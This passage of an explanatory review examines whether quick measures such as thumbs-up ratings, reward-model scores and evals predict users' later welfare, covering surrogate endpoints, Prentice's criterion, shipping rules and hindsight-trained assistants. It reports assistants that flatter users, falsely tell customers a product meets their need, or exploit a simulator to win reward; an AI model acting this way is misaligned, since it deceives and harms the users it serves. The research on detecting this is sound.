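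Students' ratings of single replies seem to depend on things other than teaching quality. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) analysed about 10,000 student submissions to find what predicted whether students called an AI tutor's feedback highly helpful. How they had engaged with the feedback was the most consistent predictor, while most measures of its teaching quality had weak or inconsistent associations with the ratings. The data are observational and include no later test, so the ratings might still predict learning in some way the quality measures missed.

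### Visible results and unpleasant effort

Preferences seem to follow results best when people can see the result before they rate and know what would have happened otherwise. The developers in METR's first trial could see that their code worked, but not that they would have finished sooner without AI. Raters comparing a preference pair can see the alternative, but may not see the result of either option. They may compare two programs without running either one. Someone comparing two plausible replies about chest pain would need a diagnosis to know which was right.

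People who can't see the result rate what they can see, such as the speed, clarity or tone of a reply. Sometimes that is a useful guide. Slow replies made programmers dislike CodeLlama-34b without preventing them from working faster than with its smaller sibling. In the mathematical section of *StudentBench*, though, faster replies went with more messages from the student, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. A student who preferred the quicker tutor there might have been right. (The researchers did not vary speed at random, and they found no such pattern in the verbal section.)

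Preference labels may also favor replies that save a pupil effort over replies that teach more. Suppose a pupil asks for help with the equation 3x + 7 = 22. One reply works through it and gives x = 5. Another asks what the pupil would subtract from both sides first. The pupil can check that 5 is correct and, with homework due, will probably prefer the first reply. A preference label collected then would reward help with finishing the homework, although the second reply may be better preparation for an exam.

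This is a plausible explanation for the harm that Bastani and colleagues found, but there is little evidence that people give an AI lower ratings for requiring useful effort. None of these trials varied effort alone while measuring both ratings and results. In the university trial, most instructors had students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer, and the aids were still popular. One student praised a tool for giving hints instead of homework answers. When Li, Bray and colleagues asked what students valued most, 49% of those who replied mentioned practice and exam preparation. The students knew they would take an exam without AI, so they had a reason to welcome work that a user with no upcoming test might resent.

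## Testing whether a quick measure can stand in for a delayed outcome

Developers choose between versions of an assistant far faster than anyone can measure how users fare. They want a quick measure, such as a reward model's score or the share of replies that get a thumbs-up, that predicts the result of a slow one. Statisticians call a quick measure used this way a surrogate. Medical researchers have studied surrogates for decades because a trial that measures deaths can take more than ten years.

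### Two medical markers that misled

People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die of heart disease, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. As *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* recounts, researchers randomly assigned 1,498 patients to one of two such drugs or a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months, because those on the drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die.

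*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the "surrogate paradox": a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging the danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists. They apply to thumbs-up ratings as follows:

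- Could the change do harm that bypasses the surrogate? A version might earn more thumbs-up and also keep people up at night.
- Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Cheerful people may both rate generously and fare well.
- Could the change raise the surrogate in one group of people, while the surrogate matters to the outcome only in another? Flattery might raise ratings mainly among users for whom ratings have little to do with benefit.

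A marker can also be useless for comparing treatments without being dangerous. Some breast cancer patients have drug treatment before surgery. If the surgeon then finds no cancer left, doctors call this a complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably prevent more relapses and deaths. Across the trials, the treatments' effects on complete response explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on relapse and death ($R^2$ = 0.03, interval 0 to 0.25).

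One explanation is that patients with less aggressive cancers do better on both measures whatever drug they get. Another is that doctors treat patients without a complete response more intensively after surgery, so the group given the weaker drug may catch up. Similarly, a user who dislikes an assistant's answer might ask a friend and end up just as well off.

Some surrogates work. In eight trials of drug treatment after surgery for one type of early breast cancer, the effect on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival. But a good surrogate can stop working. In advanced colorectal cancer, the effect on time to disease progression predicted the effect on overall survival with an $R^2$ of 0.98 across ten early trials, but 0.46 across 22 trials in a more recent analysis. Buyse and colleagues suggest that newer treatments available after progression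 may have weakened the link.

### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test for a treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. With $T$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $Y$ for the outcome, this essentially requires

$$Y \perp T \mid S$$

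In words, once you know a person's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they had tells you nothing more about their outcome.

Suppose a company compares two versions of an assistant and asks users a month later whether their problem was solved. With either version, 60% of the users who gave a thumbs-up say yes, and 30% of the rest do. The criterion holds because, once you know a user's rating, the version makes no difference to how likely they are to say yes. If the new version raises the share of thumbs-up from 50% to 60%, the share of users who say yes rises from 45% to 48%.

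Now suppose the new version gets its extra thumbs-up through flattery, and only 50% of the users who give it a thumbs-up had their problem solved. The share of solved problems then falls to 42%, even though the thumbs-up rate still rises by ten points. The criterion fails here because a thumbs-up indicates a different chance of a solved problem under each version.

### The surrogate index

A single measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several short-term outcomes into a prediction of the long-term one:

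$$\mu(S, X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, X]$$

$S$ is a set of short-term outcomes, and $X$ is what was known about each person beforehand. Researchers estimate $\mu$ from older data that include the long-term outcome. They then run a new experiment, compute the index for each participant from the short-term results, and compare the groups' average index values. For an assistant, $S$ might include first-week ratings, return visits and mood, and $Y$ might be loneliness after three months.

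Athey and colleagues tried this on a job training programme in California. Employment over the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method. The first is that treatment is as good as random, which an experiment can guarantee. An experiment does not guarantee the other two, which are that the short-term outcomes satisfy Prentice's criterion, given what was known beforehand, and that short-term and long-term outcomes are related in the same way in the older data as in the new experiment.

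Hidden common causes are a particular threat. People with a lot of free time may use a chatbot heavily in the first week and still be using it six months later. An index fitted to their records would treat heavy early use as a cause of staying. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding inflates estimates of long-term effects, and that a change could raise engagement while lowering retention.

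The method has nevertheless done well in practice. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used it to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. They predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading, then waited for the actual figures. Choosing subscribers by predicted revenue worked about as well as choosing by actual revenue. But Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, point out that the comparison had little power to detect a difference.

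Some companies hope to test changes entirely on language models that simulate users. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) treats the model's response as a surrogate for the person's. On headline experiments from the media site Upworthy, the raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Calibrating them against human data closed the gap, but a company needs more human data to check whether the calibration still holds for a new kind of change.

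### Four levels of validity

A developer deciding whether to release a change needs to know whether its effect on the quick measure predicts its effect on the outcome. In medicine, this predictive relationship is called trial-level surrogacy. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the idea to products built on language models, where the quick measure is an "eval", a test the developer runs before any user sees the change. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, distinguishes four claims people make when they call an eval valid.

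| Level | Claim | Example for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The score agrees with human judgements of single outputs | Held-out accuracy of a reward model |
| System | The score ranks different models as people do | A benchmark that matches Chatbot Arena's ranking |
| User | Within one experiment, the outcome depends on the treatment only through the surrogate | Users' ratings that satisfy Prentice's criterion |
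| Change | Across many changes, effects on the score predict effects on the outcome | Past updates that raised the score also left users better off |

The only direct test is whether changes to the model that improve the quick measure also improve the delayed outcome. Meta compared ten model versions in this way, although the outcome it used was how often users gave hearts.

Schultzberg proves that validity for users and validity for changes are independent by constructing a case of each without the other. In one case, every change raises users' ratings by one or two points, and within each experiment the outcome depends only on the rating, so Prentice's criterion always holds. But higher ratings lead to better outcomes in half the experiments and worse outcomes in the other half, as might happen if some took place in a coding tool and others in a companion app. Schultzberg sets the numbers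 so that the total effect on the outcome is either +1 or −1, whatever the rise in ratings, which makes a two-point rise just as likely to be harmful as a one-point rise.

In the opposite case, each change shifts the average rating and the average outcome by the same amount, but individual ratings and outcomes also vary for unrelated reasons. A user's rating then predicts that user's outcome poorly, and knowing which version they had would improve the prediction, so Prentice's criterion fails. A developer could still rely completely on the ratings to judge a change's average effect, because the two averages always shift together by the same amount.

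The correlation between a user's ratings and later welfare, however weak or strong, therefore isn't enough to determine whether ratings are a valid surrogate. Held-out accuracy is even further removed from welfare, because it doesn't measure any outcome for the user.

### A rule for shipping, testing or dropping a change

With enough past changes, a developer can estimate how likely a new one is to help. Schultzberg assumes that the true effects of changes on the score and on the outcome follow a joint normal distribution. Let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$ be the average effects, $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ their variances across changes, $c$ their covariance, and $\epsilon^2$ the noise variance of the new measurement. If the measured effect on the score is $x$, the effect on the outcome has the mean and variance

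$$m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{c}{\sigma_S^2 + \epsilon^2}(x - \mu_S) \qquad v = \sigma_Y^2 - \frac{c^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \epsilon^2}$$

The chance that the change fails to improve the outcome is the share of this distribution at or below zero. The developer sets a tolerable risk, say 10%, then ships the change without an A/B test if the chance of no improvement is at most 10%, drops it if the chance of improvement is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test otherwise.

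Schultzberg's running example is an invented customer support agent. The score is the share of test replies that resolve a ticket correctly, and the outcome is the share of real tickets that stay resolved for a week. Changes to the agent raise the score by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the outcome by 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true $R^2$ between the two effects is 0.6, and the measured effect on the score has a standard error of 1 point. For a change with a measured effect of $x$ points on the score, the formulas give an expected effect on the outcome of 0.05 + 0.093($x$ − 0.5) points, with a standard deviation of about 0.22.

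| Measured effect on the score | Chance of no improvement in the outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| +4 points | 4% | Ship |
| +2.94 | 10% | Ship (the threshold) |
| +1 | 33% | A/B test |
| −3.02 | 90% | Drop (the threshold) |

With an $R^2$ of 0.6, a team using this rule would ship 14% of changes, drop 6% and run an A/B test on the other 80%, even though most people would call the corresponding correlation of 0.77 strong. With an $R^2$ of 0.9, the team could decide on 43% of changes without an A/B test, and with 0.3 only 3%.

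### Noise, pooling and biased judges

Developers never see the true effects of past changes, only noisy estimates, and noise makes a good surrogate look worse than it is. In the support example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and measurement adds 1, so 80% of the observed variation is real. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and measurement adds another 0.09, so 50% of that variation is real. If the errors are unrelated, they inflate both variances but leave the covariance alone. The observed $R^2$ is therefore

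$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

A developer who took the uncorrected $R^2$ at face value might abandon a useful eval. The developer can correct for noise by subtracting the known noise variances before computing $R^2$. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measures, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average. The corrected estimate was too high by only 0.03 on average, but any single estimate was still typically off by about 0.17.

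The correction fails if the errors are correlated, which is likely when the same users supply both measures. If one group in an experiment has more cheerful people by chance, it may give more thumbs-up and also report higher welfare, even if the two versions are equally good. Sigerson and colleagues note that reshuffling the group assignments, which removes any real effects, still yields strong correlations between the estimated effects. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, errors with a correlation of 0.5 made a true $R^2$ of 0.6 look like 0.98. One solution is to split each experiment's users at random, then take the ratings from one half and the outcomes from the other.

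Pooling different kinds of change can also produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose prompt edits lower the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and model swaps raise both by 3. Within each kind, the two effects vary independently with a variance of 1, so the score can't help a developer choose between two prompt edits or two model swaps. But in the pooled data both variances are 10 and the covariance is 9, so $R^2$ is $9^2/(10 \times 10) = 0.81$. Schultzberg regards validation across very different models as the extreme case of this mistake, because developers mostly choose between small variations on one system.

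When a language model does the scoring, it may also judge the old and new versions differently. For example, suppose the judge passes 90% of the old version's good replies and fails 95% of its bad ones. The new version raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%, but its style is unfamiliar, so the judge passes only 87% of its good replies while still failing 95% of the bad ones. The measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points even though the share of good replies rose by 2 points. Scoring more replies would reduce sampling noise but not this error. To detect it, the developer needs human labels on replies from both versions.

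### Upworthy headlines and random audits

Schultzberg applied the whole procedure to public data from Upworthy, which had tested different headlines for the same article on its visitors. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of visitors who clicked. The analysis covered 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment.

Both measures were fairly precise, so noise could have lowered $R^2$ by only about a third. Corrected for noise, $R^2$ was still just 0.023. Under the rule, a headline could ship without an A/B test only if its clarity rating rose by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes went to a test. No change shipped on the basis of a poor surrogate, which is reassuring about the rule. The result is little evidence against evals in general, because clarity and clicks are different goals, and a headline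 can attract clicks by withholding the point.

A rule that works at first can fail once developers rely on it. They stop running A/B tests on changes with high scores, so they no longer learn whether high scores still lead to good outcomes, and over-optimisation would cause harm at those high scores. Schultzberg therefore recommends random audits, in which the developer runs an A/B test on a random sample of the changes that would have shipped under the rule without one. An audit needn't delay the release, since the developer can launch the change and keep a small group of users on the old version.

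In a simulation, large gains in the score suddenly stopped leading to better outcomes. Without audits, 31% of the shipped changes then failed to help, compared with a promised maximum of 10%. The A/B tests still being run on changes with middling scores detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs. Auditing 40% of the shipped changes detected it in 96% of runs, typically within three or four rounds of releases.

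### The cost of measuring welfare

Apart from the medical and job training examples, this work mostly concerns business outcomes such as revenue, clicks and resolved tickets. Applying it to user welfare is an extrapolation. The statistical methods are the same, but a company records clicks automatically for every user, whereas welfare data arrive late and only from users who answer a survey.

A standard calculation shows how many people a welfare trial needs. With $n$ people in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. To count as significant at the 5% level, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of this, the true effect $d$ must be another 0.84 standard errors out, so $d = 2.8\sqrt{2/n}$, which rearranges to

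$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

| True effect, in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 400 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 |

Many effects in the wellbeing trials of general assistants were 0.1 or smaller, even though those trials compared versions designed to be very different. An ordinary update probably has a smaller effect. If the same people are measured before and after, and their two scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score roughly halves the number of participants needed.

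If 40% of participants don't answer the final survey, a trial that needs 6,400 answers per group must recruit about 10,700 people per group. A bigger problem is that the people who drop out may differ from those who stay. Suppose two versions are equally good, but one group loses its unhappiest tenth of users from the survey while the other loses people at random. The first group will appear better off by about 0.2 standard deviations, four times the effect the trial was designed to detect. Recruiting more people doesn't remove this bias, but paying participants well and following up with those who stop using the product can reduce it.

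A trial of one change, however large, gives only one point on a graph of effects on the quick measure against effects on welfare. With ten such trials, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.86, so the quick measure could be excellent or useless. With 200 trials, the interval narrows to between 0.39 and 0.60. But 200 trials with 6,400 people per group would need over 2.5 million participants, all followed for weeks.

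Running smaller trials saves less than it seems to, because noisier welfare estimates lower the observed $R^2$. Suppose the true welfare effects of different updates have a standard deviation of 0.03. With 1,000 people per group, each estimate has a standard error of 0.045, so the noise variance is more than twice the variance of the true effects. A true $R^2$ of 0.6 would then appear as 0.19, even if the quick measure had no noise. Correcting for noise can leave large errors. In Schultzberg's simulations with a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and noise variance twice the signal variance in both measures, noise-corrected estimates of $R^2$ from 200 changes were typically off by 0.28.

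### Lessons from long experiments in industry

Online platforms have faced the problem of delayed outcomes for years. Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The platforms' standard problem was to use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a ranking change would affect the number of daily users six months later. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot developers may face a similar problem.

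Most participants thought it rare for an effect to reverse direction over time. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it couldn't find an experiment in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction. Systematic public evidence is scarce, though, and two months may be too short for some reversals to appear.

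The known reversals are concentrated in a few areas, including pricing, aggressive charging in games and content quality. Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for a random group of users, most importantly those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above a comparison group's by three months. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but rose above the control group's within a year.

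Flattery looks more like clickbait than an ordinary product change, since it pleases users immediately but may please them less over time. If the comparison holds, sycophancy is one of the areas where developers should trust short tests least. This is only an analogy, and the platforms' experiments measured long-run activity, not welfare.

The participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the outcome itself. For example, they would start with daily use this week to predict daily use in six months. Similarly, a developer who wants to predict users' loneliness after three months might do better to ask about their loneliness after one week than to count thumbs-up ratings. No one at the workshop tested this for welfare, and a one-week measurement could miss a harm that takes months to develop.

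The experts preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary user records, because hidden common causes can bias the latter. But few platforms have enough long experiments to learn from, and those they have are unrepresentative. Teams tend to stop an experiment early when its effect is very large, especially when it is obviously bad, so the long ones provide little evidence about harmful changes. Surrogates also transfer poorly between kinds of change, and teams can game them. For example, if activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification on day 7, and the prediction will no longer hold. The group concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate.

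### Calibrating cheap scores on a few outcomes

A developer without hundreds of past experiments could instead collect a small number of real outcomes for each new version. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a way to combine these with many cheap scores. They first fit a curve $f$ that converts a score $S$ into the expected outcome $Y$, using the responses that have both. The curve can never fall as its input rises, and it can take account of response length, since language models used as judges tend to favour long answers. The average outcome for a version is then estimated as

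$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(S_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(Y_j - f(S_j)\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of scored responses and $m$ the much smaller number with known outcomes. (For the correction, each $f(S_j)$ comes from a curve fitted without that response.) If the converted scores average 0.72 but the known outcomes fall short of their predictions by 0.05 on average, the estimate is 0.67.

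The second part also serves as an audit. If the average shortfall for a new version is clearly different from zero, the curve doesn't transfer to that version, and the developer should refit it or stop using it to estimate outcomes. Requiring an average shortfall near zero is weaker than Prentice's criterion, because errors for individual users may cancel out. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 known outcomes per version.

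The method was tested on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts answered by five language model set-ups. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the cheap scores, and GPT-5 supplied the "outcomes" at about 16 times the price. Across all the conditions tried, calibration that included response length put 94% of pairs of set-ups in the right order, compared with 91% for the raw scores. Calibration improved the estimates themselves much more. The 95% confidence intervals from raw scores never contained the true value, while the calibrated ones did about 95% of the time. One set-up was instructed to be unhelpful, and the audit found that the curve overestimated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

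Landesberg and Narayan propose the method for delayed outcomes such as user satisfaction, but GPT-5's rating of a text is another judgement of the same response rather than a delayed outcome, so a cheaper model can predict it fairly well. A conversation's score probably predicts how the user feels a month later much less accurately.

The score's correlation with the outcome limits how much it can reduce the number of follow-up answers needed. If the correlation is $\rho$ and scores are plentiful, that number is multiplied by about $1 - \rho^2$. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,400 follow-up answers per group without the score, 1,200 with a correlation of 0.9, and 5,800 with a correlation of 0.3. At a correlation of 0.3, a small audit with 200 follow-up answers would measure the average shortfall only to within about 0.13 standard deviations either way, so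 it could pass a version whose harm to welfare was larger than most of the effects in the wellbeing trials.

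## Validating and training reward models on later outcomes

A reward model learns to predict its labels, so several researchers propose changing the labels. A developer could ask raters which reply they prefer after they have seen the consequences, rather than on first reading, or could use the consequences themselves as the label. Such labels could also be used for validation, with held-out accuracy defined as the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the reply that turned out better for the user.

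### Hindsight feedback

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study replies that matter because of what the user does next. A rater who judges such a reply straight away has to predict what will follow, and the reply itself can distort the prediction. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ how well the user can expect to fare by acting on $z$ when the world is in state $s$. Liang and colleagues define two values, simplified here:

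$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

In the foresight value, $b$ is what the user believes about the world after reading the reply. In the hindsight value, $P$ comes from a simulator that has no access to the conversation. A reply can raise the foresight value by making the user act more wisely or by making the user too hopeful, but it can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the user does.

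Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and the one on offer has a 10% chance of being 8K. A suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant claims that this one is suitable, the customer becomes 95% sure and buys it. The foresight value, which is based on the customer's belief, is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but the hindsight value, which is based on what the customer actually gets, is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average. If the assistant replies honestly, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0 on both measures. Raters therefore prefer the false claim when they rely on foresight and the honest reply when they have hindsight.

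The training procedure, called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), has four steps:

1. A real or simulated customer talks to two assistants and decides, after each conversation, what to buy.
2. A language model simulates the result, such as the customer finding that the television lacks 8K.
3. A rater sees the result together with the conversation and picks the better service.
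4. The developer trains on these choices as on any other preference pairs.

### Shopping advice with and without hindsight

Liang and colleagues tested the procedure on shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses, with 10,000 training pairs for each. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, the rater and the simulator. Each customer had one essential requirement and chose among three options, whose features only the assistant could see. Buying an unsuitable option scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable option was $1,438 scored 0.77.

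The table gives the shopping results for assistants built on Llama 2 7B. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the rater judged | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, and would have been better off buying nothing. PPO on immediate ratings lowered utility significantly more than DPO did, as one would expect if optimising a bad target more strongly makes things worse. With hindsight feedback, average utility was positive, but at 0.18 it was still far below the 1 that consistently good advice would earn.

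Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of finished assistant with 200 people, half using each kind. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant about the products, made a choice and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item. A return counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
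|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that stopped at the first rating would have found no difference between the two assistants. First ratings had no detectable relationship with true utility among users of the assistant trained on immediate ratings, but they did among users of the other assistant. The same first rating therefore meant different things for the two assistants, which made it an unreliable surrogate for true utility when comparing them.

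The effect is large, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios for its 200 participants. The replies were pre-written, so everyone who asked the same question of the same assistant in a scenario read the same answer, yet the published significance tests treat the participants as independent. Participants didn't spend their own money, and the researchers assigned their needs, which removes the hardest part of judging advice. The training labels came from a language model, which Liang and colleagues checked against people in another ten scenarios. It matched the majority's preferred store in all ten, which is consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 70% to 100%.

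Feedback given in hindsight also reflects only what the user finds out. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models qualified, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the customer had no reason to complain and never learned about the cheaper machine. Liang and colleagues also tried an "oracle" version, in which the rater sees the full information, and it too aligned ratings with utility. Outside a simulation, people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

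### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator need not be accurate, because its errors don't depend on the assistant's reply and so the assistant gains nothing by misleading the user about the world. They tested this by using the small assistant model as its own simulator. Under PPO, utility was 0.12 with this simulator, 0.18 with the larger one, and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

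In a single case, a simulator error does harm only if it reverses the order of the two replies. In the television example, if the simulator puts the chance of 8K at 40% instead of 10%, the hindsight value of the false claim is still −0.2, and the rater still prefers the honest reply. At 70%, the value is +0.4, and training rewards the false claim.

Over many cases, the assistant can still exploit the simulator without deceiving it. The simulator will overrate some actions, and the assistant can steer users towards them. Suppose the simulator tends to underestimate how often people regret quitting a job without having another one. An assistant that encourages people to quit then gets better simulated results, so training makes it encourage more people to quit. The assistant is then over-optimised against the simulator instead of the rater. There is less opportunity for this in shopping, where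 a table records whether each television has 8K, than in advice about something like a reconciliation, where the simulator has to predict whether it will last.

The theory supporting the method doesn't remove this problem. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater's choices approach the ideal ones as the rater sees further ahead. If the rater sees $N$ steps, the part left out can change the comparison by at most

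$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible rewards per step. The bound covers what happens after the rater stops looking, not mistakes in what the simulator shows. It also shrinks slowly for gradual effects. If each step is a day, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and daily rewards differ by at most 1, the bound starts near 100. It is still 92 after a week, and falls to 2.5 after a year.

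Training a simulator with the Bradley–Terry objective, the usual method of fitting a reward model, could make the simulator less accurate and so less useful for improving the reward model's labels. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports that when researchers continued training a fairly accurate simulator this way, on pairwise comparisons from a truthful judge, between 33 and 43 percentage points of its probability moved to outcomes that never occur in the situation it was describing. A planning system that relied on the simulator then avoided safe actions. More comparisons didn't help, because the distorted probabilities are the ones that best satisfy the objective.

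Events that have already happened are a safer source of training data. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a way to train a forecasting model on them. The model makes a prediction using only information from before a chosen date, and is rewarded according to what later happened. Unlike a simulated outcome, a real one adds information the model didn't have. The model predicts events in the world, so applying the method to users' lives would require records of how those users fared.

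### Follow-up surveys of regret and benefit

Providers can get such records directly by asking users. In their August 2026 position paper, Anderson and colleagues call on providers to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users who choose it could agree to answer questions days or weeks later, for example about regret or progress towards a goal. Anderson and colleagues would use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only after validation. They would keep immediate preference as the target for summaries, code and information retrieval.

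Training needs a reward for each reply, but a later survey gives only one answer for a whole conversation. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to address this, which require very different amounts of resources. The least demanding is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's point of view. Someone would still have to show that these scores predict outcomes. The second is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation, and to reward each reply for the change in that prediction. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out.

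The intermediate option has a useful mathematical property. Let $\Phi_t$ be the predicted chance, after reply $t$, that the user will later report a benefit, and let $Y$ be 1 if the user does and 0 otherwise. Each reply earns $\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$, and the follow-up answer adds a final $Y - \Phi_T$. In the total, the intermediate predictions cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}) + (Y-\Phi_T) = Y-\Phi_0$$

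If the prediction starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7, falls to 0.4, and the user then reports a benefit, the rewards are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 0.5. The assistant has no influence on $\Phi_0$, the prediction before its first reply, so it can increase the total only by improving the real outcome. But if the developer never collects $Y$, the total is $\Phi_T - \Phi_0$, and the policy learns to end conversations in ways the predictor overrates.

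Anderson and colleagues propose this programme but don't test it. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues shows that researchers can collect ratings of advice two to three weeks later, though its participants were paid. In ordinary use, fewer people would reply, and regret may affect who does. Suppose 20% of users regret following one version's advice, and only 20% of them answer the survey, compared with 40% of other users. The survey would then show 11% regret. If a second version causes regret in 30% of users but puts them off so much that only 10% of them answer, the survey would show 10%, making the worse version look slightly better.

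A harmed user may also feel no regret. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 conversations in which users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret, and many would have reported being satisfied in a survey. Regret is a better measure when later events show users their mistake, such as when a message they sent ends a friendship.

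Following up with users also raises privacy objections. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-ups should be optional and collect as little as possible, and that the present alternative is to optimise for engagement without checking its long-run effects. Their reply is fair for evaluation, where a few thousand volunteers may be enough, but weaker for training, which needs many more responses and would give a company a lasting record of its users' setbacks.

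### Return visits as a reward

A company already knows which users come back and doesn't need to survey them to find out. It could train a model to predict return visits from a conversation and use the score as a reward. The classifier in Li, Nath and colleagues' *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* makes this kind of prediction, but they used it to choose which versions to test rather than to train one.

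A return visit takes the user some time, so it is stronger evidence of satisfaction than a thumbs-up. It also happens later, when the user may know whether the advice worked. Someone whose program crashed because of the assistant's code has a reason to go elsewhere. When users can see the results and have alternatives, return visits over several months could therefore provide some of the information that hindsight feedback is meant to simulate.

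But people also return because the first answer failed. Suppose version A solves the problem for 70 of 100 users and version B for 50. With either version, 40% of the users whose problem was solved return within a week with a new problem, and 60% of the rest return to try again. Version A gets 46 return visits and version B gets 50, so training on return visits would favour the version that solves fewer problems.

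Measuring return visits over a longer window would filter out repeated attempts at one problem but not dependence, because a dependent user may return for months. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time while wanting it more, and a count of their visits would tend to reflect how much they wanted it. A company could also ask users whether they are glad to be using the assistant as much as they do, and not count a rise in visits as progress if the answers get worse.

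### An added signal for empowerment

Sharma and colleagues found that a standard reward model did little to discourage disempowering replies, and they call for reward models that include empowerment as a training signal. They don't build one. The simplest design would add a second score to the first:

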